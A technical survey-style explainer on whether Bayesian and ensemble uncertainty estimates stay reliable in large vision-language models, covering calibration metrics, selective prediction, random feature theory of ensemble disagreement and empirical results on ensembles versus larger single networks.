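# Reliability of Bayesian and ensemble uncertainty estimates in large vision-language models

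## Calibration, ensembles and Bayesian approximations explained

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together to match them, answer questions or generate text. VLMs make mistakes, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore compute an uncertainty estimate for each answer, a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. They write software that abstains, raises an alarm or calls a person when the number gets too high. The two best-founded methods for estimating uncertainty are ensembles, which compare several separately trained networks, and Bayesian approximations, which treat the network's own parameters as uncertain. Researchers developed both on networks far smaller than a modern VLM. Finding out whether the estimates stay reliable at the larger size mostly takes experiments, but also some mathematics.

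### The models

The simplest VLMs only match images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best known of these, CLIP. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of N matching image-text pairs, computes the similarity of all N × N combinations, and adjusts the encoders to raise it for the N true pairs and lower it for the rest. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per category and CLIP compares the photograph with each. A softmax then turns the similarity scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which serve as the model's confidence. These probabilities depend on which captions the user wrote, so adding "wolf" to the list lowers the probability of "dog".

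*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which keeps the two encoders but learns to classify each image-text combination in the batch separately as matching or not. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe its successor in *SigLIP 2*, with image encoders ranging from 86 million to 1 billion parameters.

ViLT and BEiT-3 answer questions about an image by choosing from a fixed list. Annotators wrote the answers in VQAv2, the standard data set for this task, freely, but *ViLT* (2021) notes that researchers commonly turn the task into a choice among 3,129 answers. Wang, Bao and colleagues trained Microsoft's BEiT-3 this way in *Image as a Foreign Language* (2022), using the most frequent answers in the training set as the list.

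Generative VLMs produce answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers commonly build them by joining an image encoder like CLIP's or SigLIP's to a large language model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot movements.

The definitions below apply almost directly to CLIP, SigLIP, ViLT and BEiT-3, which score every candidate answer. They apply less directly to generative models, which assign probabilities to sequences of tokens, because many sequences mean the same thing. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a token-level probability therefore mixes variation in wording with doubt about the content.

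### Over-parameterised relative to what?

A model is over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly, so the term only makes sense relative to a data set. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) measures this with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. A network that can fit a million examples is over-parameterised for a data set of ten thousand and under-parameterised for one of a billion.

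Large models are usually under-parameterised relative to their pretraining data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training language models on random bit strings, which contain no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. Its example of a current model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, around 7 terabytes. That model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of its training text, and text cannot be compressed by that much. VLM pretraining looks similar. SigLIP 2 used 10 billion images, ten for every parameter of its largest image encoder, and Radford and colleagues wrote that with 400 million image-text pairs over-fitting was "not a major concern" for CLIP.

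A network that is under-parameterised relative to its pretraining data can be heavily over-parameterised relative to the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to one task. The VQAv2 training set, for example, has about 500,000 questions. Memorising one answer out of 3,129 takes at most 11.6 bits, so memorising all the answers takes at most about 6 million bits. The 1.9 billion parameters of the full-size BEiT-3 could hold nearly 7 billion bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough, because they measured text models and because VQAv2 gives partial credit to some answers, but a thousandfold margin leaves plenty of room for error. The difference between the two stages affects how theorems about ensembles apply to VLMs. Those that Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*,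 for instance, concern over-parameterised models, so applying them to a VLM requires an argument about which stage of its training they describe.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration as

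P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this directly, because hardly any two answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and compares, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

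ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m. Take 100 answers in three bins:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.08, or 8 points. Overall, the model is right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, so its net overconfidence is 6 points. The ECE is larger because it uses the absolute gap in each bin, so the bottom bin's underconfidence doesn't offset the overconfidence in the others.

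Errors within a bin cancel out. The 30 answers in the middle row might be 15 that are right 90% of the time and 15 that are right 30% of the time, and the ECE would be the same. ECE also changes with the number and placement of the bins, one reason Gillis and Trappenberg call measuring calibration "delicate". Small differences in ECE between two methods deserve little weight, especially when the bins differ.

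### Discrimination and the decision to abstain

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of exactly 70%. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain because it is the same for right and wrong answers. A threshold of 70% accepts every answer, with a 30% error rate, and any higher threshold accepts none. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) use a general version of this case in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* to separate calibration from the ability to tell good answers from bad.

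Discrimination is how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. A model that reports 70% confidence for every answer also scores 0.5.

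Conversely, a model can be badly calibrated but separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Suppose it is right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but with bins of ordinary width its ECE is about 0.29, because its average confidence is nearly 0.99 and its accuracy is 0.70. This model is far better for abstention than the calibrated one, provided someone finds a cut-off in the narrow gap between 0.98 and 0.99.

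Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those. Coverage at risk, or C@R, is the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate on them at or below R. Suppose ten answers, ordered from most to least confident, turn out right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong. C@20% is 80%, since the top eight contain one error (12.5%) and adding the ninth would raise the rate to 22%. C@10% is only 40%, half what it would be if the fifth answer were right, although the list's AUROC is fairly high at 0.86. The constant-70% model has zero coverage at both levels.

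This sensitivity to a few confident errors makes C@R appealing at low R, since those are the errors that do harm in practice. But C@R makes the model look better than it would in real use, because the calculation picks the best threshold using the test answers, as Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge, and a deployed system doesn't have those answers.

### Temperature scaling

The least computationally demanding fix for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number, T, before turning them into probabilities. With two candidate answers scored 2 and 0, the softmax gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 88%. Dividing by T = 2 lowers that to 73%. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Guo and colleagues fitted T on labelled examples held out from training, which reduced the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from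 16.5% to 1.3%.

Their paper is also the source of the common belief that modern networks are overconfident, but that finding was about the networks of 2017. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction.

Temperature scaling cannot change which answer comes first on a given question, so accuracy stays the same. It also cannot change the ranking of questions by confidence when there are only two possible answers, or when the output layer scores each answer separately, as it does for ViLT and BEiT-3 on VQAv2. With a softmax over three or more answers, the ranking can shift somewhat. For example, Wieczorek and colleagues tested the large version of BEiT-3 on NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.012 but left C@1% unchanged at 41.14%.

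A second limit is that the fitted T is right only for data like the held-out examples. Under distribution shift, when the data a model or monitor is used on differs from the data it was fitted on, a rescaled model can be as confidently wrong as before. Correcting for this requires a score that rises on unfamiliar inputs, which ensembles and Bayesian methods should supply.

### Averaging over weights

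Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's parameters, or weights. Many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well, and on a new image they might give different answers. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them in play. It starts from a prior distribution over weights w, updates it on the training data D, and arrives at the posterior over weights, p(w | D). The prediction for an input x is then an average over the posterior, the Bayesian model average:

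p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

Nobody can compute the integral for a real network, so the right-hand side approximates it by averaging the network's predictions for the same input over M weight settings, however those are obtained.

Having M predictions instead of one makes it possible to ask where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The standard way to separate them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is: 0 bits for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

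H[average prediction] = average of H[each prediction] + mutual information

The average of the individual entropies is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which weight setting produced it. For an ensemble, as Kirsch (2024) explains in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, this amounts to the disagreement among members. Four cases with two members and two possible answers show how the split behaves:

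| Member A | Member B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the top row, each member is fairly sure, but the two contradict each other. One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), each with an entropy of 0.47 bits. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 1 bit, and the difference of 0.53 bits measures their disagreement. Two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have the same average and the same total entropy but no disagreement, so someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell the two cases apart.

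When two members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), their top answers differ, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report a known criticism of mutual information, that it can understate epistemic uncertainty when members disagree but each has low confidence. For this reason, some researchers prefer to measure the distance between each pair of members' predictions.

The bottom row matters most for safety. When the members confidently agree on an answer, every quantity in the row is close to zero even if the answer is wrong, so the ensemble cannot flag a mistake that all its members share.

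The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how one sets up the problem. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a "modeling convention" rather than a property of the data, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and epistemic under another. For example, uncertainty about a blurred traffic light looks irreducible when the model's input is a single frame, but adding the next frame can reduce it.

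### Where the weight settings come from

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. It typically has five members, which takes five times the compute of a single network in both training and use. Whether this counts as Bayesian is partly a matter of definition. The members are draws from the distribution of networks that the training procedure produces, which need not be the posterior. Kirsch studies that distribution itself. In practice, deep ensembles are the benchmark for other methods.

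Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout limits over-fitting by switching off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network several times, with different units off each time. It needs no extra training if the network was already trained with dropout. A weakness is that the dropout rate also affects how much the passes disagree, so the uncertainty estimate partly reflects a setting chosen to limit over-fitting.

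The Laplace approximation also starts from a trained network. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around them. The Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights barely raises the training loss and narrow where the loss rises steeply. The second derivatives of the loss set these widths. The full matrix of second derivatives has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it impractical for a large network, so practitioners simplify it or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The last-layer version takes little compute but ignores uncertainty about the features that earlier layers produce.

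Variational training changes the training run itself. In the common version, each weight gets a mean and a variance in place of a single value. Training then looks for the distribution q over weights that minimises

λ × (average training loss for weights drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term grows as q moves away from the prior, and λ sets how much the data count relative to it. At test time, one draws several sets of weights from q, makes a prediction with each and averages the predictions. Wieczorek and colleagues use 64 draws. Variational methods were for years poorly suited to large transformers, the architecture behind today's VLMs. Wieczorek and colleagues use a newer optimiser, IVON, that makes such training practical.

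Dropout, the Laplace approximation and variational training of this kind explore the neighbourhood of one solution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can reach quite different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg see this as the main reason why the first three methods, which need less compute, tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

### Sampling answers is not sampling weights

A shortcut for estimating uncertainty in generative models is to ask the same question several times (say, ten times), with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a well-known score of this type, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if a natural language inference model judges that each follows from the other. The model that gives the answers does not need retraining.

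The spread it measures differs from the spread over weights, because all ten answers are draws from p(y | x, w) with w held fixed. With w fixed, the mutual information is zero. In the top row of the table, suppose a lab has trained only member A, which puts 90% on "walk" and 10% on "don't walk". A thousand sampled answers will split close to 900 to 100 and give an entropy near 0.47 bits. More samples would improve the estimate of member A's output, but they would not show that another training run would have produced member B, with the preferences reversed. To measure the 0.53 bits of disagreement between the two, one has to change the weights, by any of the four methods above, and collect answers from each version.

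Answer sampling can still be useful. Its scores often correlate with errors, and it is reasonable to distrust a model that contradicts itself. But Gillis and Trappenberg note that these scores do not target a posterior, and that no guarantee attached to them holds when the model, prompt or domain changes. Results for answer sampling, good or bad, are not evidence about whether Bayesian or ensemble estimates work at scale.

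### From score to monitor

A monitor is a rule that turns an uncertainty score into an action, such as raising an alarm, abstaining or handing over to a person. The simplest monitor compares the score with a threshold. In selective prediction, the action is to abstain.

The choice of score determines which failures a monitor can catch. With a threshold of 0.3 bits on the four cases in the entropy table, a monitor that uses the epistemic part raises an alarm only for the two members that confidently contradict each other. One that uses total entropy also raises it for the pair at (0.5, 0.5) and the pair that vaguely disagrees. Neither raises an alarm when both members confidently make the same mistake. Total entropy is better here for catching wrong answers, because a 50/50 answer is wrong half the time whatever the cause. But when the aim is to find inputs unlike the training data, an alarm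 for an ambiguous photograph wastes someone's attention.

A system that raises an alarm when an answer's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold can miss a failure by letting a wrong answer through, or raise a false alarm on a right one. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a score that more reliably ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones.

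## What has been proved about disagreement among over-parameterised models

In a model simple enough to analyse with linear algebra, Dern and colleagues found that disagreement among ensemble members depends on the members' size as well as on the training data. Larger members can reduce disagreement a hundredfold with the same training data, even though disagreement is supposed to be high on inputs those data did not cover.

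### Random feature regression

A random feature model is roughly a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer turns an input x into D numbers, called features, using random parameters that are drawn once and then fixed. A typical feature is a ReLU, which is zero on one side of a random boundary and rises in a straight line on the other. The second layer adds up the features using weights that are adjusted during training.

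Suppose there are N training examples, each with a number y to predict. When the number of weights, D, is larger than N, the model is over-parameterised, and in general infinitely many weight settings fit every example exactly. Dern and colleagues take the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also reaches if all the weights start at zero. Each ensemble member draws its own random features and fits the same data.

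As D grows, the randomness averages out. All that matters about a pair of inputs is then the average product of their feature values, k(x, x′), which is called the kernel and works as a measure of similarity. In the limit of infinite D (infinite width), the prediction is

h∞(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

K is the N × N table of kernel values between training inputs, and k_N(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. Nothing in this formula is random, so two infinitely wide models fitted to the same data are identical.

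### The equivalence theorem

The paper's main theorem is that the average prediction of infinitely many over-parameterised models, each of finite width D, equals that of a single infinitely wide model, h∞, at every input.

The proof splits each feature's value at a new input into two parts. The first is a linear function of that feature's values at the training inputs, and it contributes exactly h∞(x) to every member's prediction. The second is uncorrelated with those values and adds a random positive or negative amount to each member's prediction. These amounts must average to zero for the theorem to hold.

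With Gaussian features they do, because the remainder is then fully independent of the training values. Dern and colleagues state the result for a much wider class of features, but that part of their proof contains an error. They divide each term of a sum by a different positive number and assume that this cannot make the total larger. It can if the terms have different signs, because terms that cancelled before may no longer cancel.

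The theorem fails in a small example. Take one training example with y = 1, and let each feature be one of two equally likely kinds. Kind A has the value 1 at both the training input and a new input. Kind B has the value 2 at the training input and 0 at the new input. The infinitely wide model predicts 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 at the new input. A model with two features predicts 1 if it draws two of kind A (probability 1/4), 0.2 if it draws one of each (probability 1/2) and 0 if it draws two of kind B (probability 1/4). These predictions average 0.35, not 0.2.

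The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/D, and with 200 features the ensemble's average is about 0.201. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) found corrections of the same order to the average training and test errors of random feature models with a penalty on large weights. These corrections arise because predictions depend nonlinearly on a kernel that varies between draws of features. The theorem is therefore exact for Gaussian features and a good approximation for others when D is large.

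The paper's experiments fit this reading. With 6 training examples and 200 features, the average of 10,000 models was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model. With ReLU features and D only slightly above N, the two often differed. Dern and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, but the 1/D discrepancy may have contributed.

### Finite budgets and small penalties

Real ensembles are finite, so a more practical comparison fixes the total number of features, for example by comparing a single model with 1,000 features to five models with 200 each. Dern and colleagues bound the squared difference between the two predictors by a term of order 1/D plus a term that depends on the required confidence. The second term does not shrink as D grows, so the bound alone does not prove that the difference becomes negligible.

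For Gaussian features, the variance formula in the next subsection gives a more precise answer. With 100 training examples, the variance of the single 1,000-feature model's random error is proportional to 1/899. For the average of five 200-feature models, it is proportional to 1/495, almost twice as large. If each of the five has 10,000 features and the single model has 50,000, the gap is under 1%. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles*, proved a related result for test error: when each option uses its best penalty on large weights, splitting a fixed number of parameters among more models raises the error.

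Such a penalty, called a ridge penalty, adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss, so the model no longer fits the data exactly. Dern and colleagues prove that the penalty changes the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model by at most a constant times λ, so if the two agree without it, they still almost agree when λ is small.

Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices. Ensembles did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters, in line with earlier findings by Abe and colleagues. As the members grew past the size needed to fit the training set, their ensemble's errors came to resemble those of a single large network more closely. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles resembled each other much more than either resembled a single large network. Dern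 and colleagues suspect this is because large networks train less stably, but they did not investigate.

### What the variance measures

The variance among members at an input is their average squared distance from the average member. If the average member predicts h∞, then

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

The right-hand side is the expected squared gap between a finite model and its infinite-width limit when both are fitted to the same data. In the paper's words, ensemble variance "quantifies how predictions change if we increase model capacity." Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, is supposed to be the part that more data could reduce.

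The error in the proof hardly affects this conclusion. The right-hand side exceeds the variance by the squared difference between the average member and h∞. This excess is of order 1/D², while the variance is of order 1/D. In the example with two kinds of features, the excess at D = 200 is about 0.2% of the variance.

For Gaussian features there is an exact formula, valid when D is larger than N + 1:

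Var[h(x)] = r²(x) × ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where r²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k_N(x)

The first factor, r²(x), is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and conditioning it on the training examples gives a Bayesian posterior. The posterior variance is zero at the training inputs and typically grows with distance from them. The second factor, ‖h∞‖² = yᵀ K⁻¹ y, measures how complicated a function has to be to fit the data and is the same for every x. D appears only in the denominator.

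With N = 100 training examples, the denominator is 99 for D = 200 features and 9,899 for D = 10,000. Adding these features without adding examples therefore reduces the variance at every input by a factor of about 100, and the standard deviation by a factor of about 10.

This can disable a monitor that uses a fixed threshold. Suppose that with D = 200 the variance is around 0.01 on familiar inputs and 0.10 on unfamiliar ones, and an engineer sets the alarm at 0.05. After an upgrade to D = 10,000, the variances are around 0.0001 and 0.001, so the alarm never sounds. The ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC, is unchanged. An alarm at 0.0005 would work as well as the old one did, but the engineer has to know to reset it. Someone who took low variance as evidence that the larger models had learned more would conclude that the unfamiliar inputs had become safe.

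Adding data can also increase the variance, whereas a sensible measure of ignorance would not increase when the model sees more examples. If D stays at 200 while N rises from 100 to 190, the denominator drops from 99 to 9. The extra examples can't raise r²(x) or lower ‖h∞‖², so the variance at an input goes up unless r²(x) falls there by more than a factor of 11.

### When the ranking fails too

The factor that multiplies r²(x) does not depend on x when the features are Gaussian, but it can when they are not.

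Dern and colleagues give a counterexample in the smallest possible case, with one training example and one feature. They construct two new inputs with the same r²(x), but the variance among ensemble members is 16/9 times as large at the first as at the second. The variances differ because fitting the weight involves dividing by the feature's value at the training input, which amplifies the noise from features that respond weakly there. If the second input's posterior variance is raised by 50%, its ensemble variance is still lower than the first's. A monitor that ranks inputs by disagreement would then rank the two in the opposite order from the Bayesian posterior.

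The same thing happens with standard features. In the main ReLU experiment, 20,000 models with 200 features each were fitted to six points from a noisy sine wave. The variance among the models followed a markedly different curve from the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process. The mismatch persisted across random seeds, with two-dimensional inputs and with another activation function. These experiments compare two measures of uncertainty but don't test which better predicts errors, so they don't show that ensemble variance would make the worse monitor.

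### Random starts keep disagreement alive

The formula for Gaussian features implies that disagreement disappears as members become infinitely wide. This result depends on the adjustable weights starting at zero, whereas the members of a deep ensemble start from random weights in every layer.

A theorem from 2018 by Jacot and colleagues, which *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) restates, covers random starts. In a standard infinite-width limit, a network trained to convergence on squared error computes

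f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

X stands for the training inputs and f₀ for the random function the network computes before training. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. In this limit, Θ is the same for every member. Training removes the differences between members at the training inputs, but elsewhere each member's output still depends partly on its own f₀, however wide the networks are.

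In a random feature model whose trainable weights start at random values, scaled so that f₀ has covariance k, Θ equals k. The variance in the infinite-width limit is then exactly r²(x), the Gaussian process posterior variance. The choice of initial weights therefore determines whether the variance vanishes as width grows. The theory does not predict that disagreement must vanish in large deep ensembles, so experiments are needed to explain the collapse of epistemic uncertainty that Kirsch observed as networks grew.

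When all layers train, Θ differs from k and the ensemble generally no longer matches a Bayesian posterior. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) compares the two for wide classifiers, using a Gaussian approximation to the ensemble and a Laplace approximation to the posterior. The two approximations have the same mean, but the one to the posterior is always more uncertain. If the approximations are accurate, very wide ensembles are overconfident by Bayesian standards.

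### Are deep ensembles Bayesian after all?

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Dern and colleagues. It proves that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior learned from the data. Choosing a prior this way is called empirical Bayes.

The argument starts from the likelihood, the probability that a given weight setting assigns to the training data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to add up to 1. If every weight setting the prior allows has the same likelihood, the rescaling cancels it, and the posterior equals the prior.

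If any prior is allowed, the training data are most probable under one that puts all its mass on weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. Ordinary training searches for such settings. If all M members of an ensemble reach the maximum, a prior that gives each of them probability 1/M is optimal in this sense. All M have the same likelihood, so this prior is also the posterior, and averaging over the members is exact Bayesian averaging.

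The proof is sound, but it gives little reason to trust the resulting uncertainty estimates. A single network that reaches the maximum satisfies the same conditions, with a prior that puts probability 1 on its weights, and so does an ensemble of five identical copies. Both perform exact Bayesian averaging in the theorem's sense, yet both give zero epistemic uncertainty on every input. The 200-feature and 10,000-feature ensembles also qualify, since all their members fit the data exactly, although their variances differ by a factor of 100. Satisfying the theorem's conditions therefore does not show which of these estimates is reliable.

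Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem offers no criterion for choosing the prior that gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that these priors are arguably "too strong" because the data never update them. They suggest that a more diverse set of members, or a prior spread around the best weight settings, might do better. Their disagreement with Dern and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that some prior turns the ensemble into a posterior, while Dern and colleagues find that the ensemble's spread often does not match the posterior from a prior fixed in advance.

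The theorem also requires the members to reach exactly the same likelihood, and even a tiny difference in average loss can make their likelihoods very different. Suppose two models fine-tuned on the roughly 500,000 training questions of VQAv2 differ by 0.0001 in average log loss. Over the whole data set that adds up to 50, so one likelihood is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the other. A posterior that started with equal weights on the two models would put almost all its weight on the better one, while a deep ensemble would still weight them equally.

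### How much of this applies to vision-language models

Everything Dern and colleagues prove about variance assumes that members fit their training data exactly. VLM pretraining is very unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because the data usually exceed what the model could memorise. For the under-parameterised case, Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the infinite ensemble behaves like a kernel model with a ridge penalty. Averaging then smooths the predictions in a way that widening a single model does not. Because the members' average no longer matches the infinitely wide model, their disagreement can no longer be interpreted as the effect of adding capacity.

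Fine-tuning comes closer, since BEiT-3 could easily memorise the answers in VQAv2, but fine-tuning runs often stop before the model fits the training data exactly. The house-price results are somewhat reassuring, because Dern and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on validation data, whether or not it fitted the training set exactly. However, these were small networks predicting a single number, not choosing among answers or generating text.

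Feature learning is the bigger obstacle, because a VLM's features come from training, and fine-tuning can change them further. Kim describes extending that analysis from frozen to trained features as a separate problem. The choice of infinite-width limit also matters. According to the forum post *generalization and infinite width*, very wide networks generalise poorly under the standard way of scaling the weights and "as well as possible" under another, called mean-field. No theorem discussed here gives the rate at which disagreement among fine-tuned VLMs should change with their size, and inferring one from D − N − 1 would be a mistake.

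An ensemble of output layers fitted on one frozen, pretrained encoder is the case that most resembles random feature regression. In the theorem, however, members disagree because each draws its own features, and these output layers all share the same ones. If they start at zero and train to the exact fit with the smallest weight norm on the same examples, they end up with identical weights and agree on every input, including images unlike any in the training data. Any disagreement has to come from variation that the engineer builds in, such as random starting weights or different subsets of the data.

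## Experiments that vary network and ensemble size

Most experiments on how disagreement changes with size use image classifiers far smaller than a VLM. These classifiers learn their own features, unlike random feature models. The largest experiments so far use language models.

### How deep ensembles became the benchmark

Deep ensembles earned their reputation on image tasks. Gillis and Trappenberg trace it to comparisons by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) and Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in which ensembles did better than the alternatives, particularly under distribution shift. Recent studies still find this. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On shifted images, deep ensembles had an ECE of 0.206, against 0.323 for single networks. This is a large improvement, but an average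 gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still bad calibration. Accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 57.5%.

How members differ also matters. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compares deep ensembles for medical image segmentation with ensembles whose members each train on a different part of the data. The deep ensembles were better calibrated and detected failures better, with similar segmentation quality. For networks that process graphs, however, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembling improved the log loss by less than 3%, even under distribution shift, because the members made very similar predictions.

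Ensembles have an advantage on images partly because averaging predictions lowers confidence wherever members disagree, which helps when the members are overconfident. Temperature scaling can also reduce overconfidence in a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Rahaman and Thiery (2021), who found that the ensembles' lead narrows once the members are calibrated.

Averaging the predictions of calibrated ensemble members can make calibration worse. Suppose two members answer yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those, but their averaged confidence on them is still 80%, so the ensemble is underconfident.

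### Ensembles against single larger networks

An ensemble of five networks has five times the parameters of one, so a fair comparison would include a single larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members provides anything that such a network lacks. They trained five copies of each architecture, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on the much larger ImageNet.

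As expected, members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but each member was also less certain on shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared shifted and ordinary images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference in disagreement shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. If the individual networks' uncertainty is already known, their disagreement therefore adds little information about whether an image is shifted.

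The shifted images in these tests still showed classes the networks had been trained on. Some came from a new round of collection, some came from another source, and some had artificial blur or fog. The result may not hold for images of objects from classes absent from the training data.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network that performed about equally well. For each image, they measured how much each option improved on a single ResNet-18, using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. The two sets of improvements correlated at 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones, about as closely as those of two equally good ensembles would. Ensembling and widening therefore mostly help on the same images, which fits the later proof that, in random feature models, ensemble disagreement measures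 the effect of adding capacity.

Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, performance on ordinary images largely predicted performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they mixed different architectures. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve performance, since training one large network to match an ensemble can be difficult. However, they object to treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as a separate source of information about epistemic uncertainty.

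### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch's explanation for why disagreement shrinks in large models starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles, each averaging the predictions of M separately trained networks. As M grows, every member's prediction approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. The members therefore come to agree on every input, including inputs unlike the training data, even though the individual networks inside them disagree as much as before.

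In the example of two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), treating each network as a separate member gives 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty out of a total of 1 bit. With two networks of each kind, we can instead form two members that each average one network of each kind. Both members then predict (0.5, 0.5), so the total is still 1 bit but the epistemic part is zero. The grouping has turned 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, although neither the networks nor the data have changed.

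Kirsch tested this with 24 Wide-ResNets, a family of image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10. He divided the same networks into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group as one ensemble member. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. Disagreement between the groups shrank as they grew larger, even though the average over all 24 networks, and therefore the total entropy, stayed the same.

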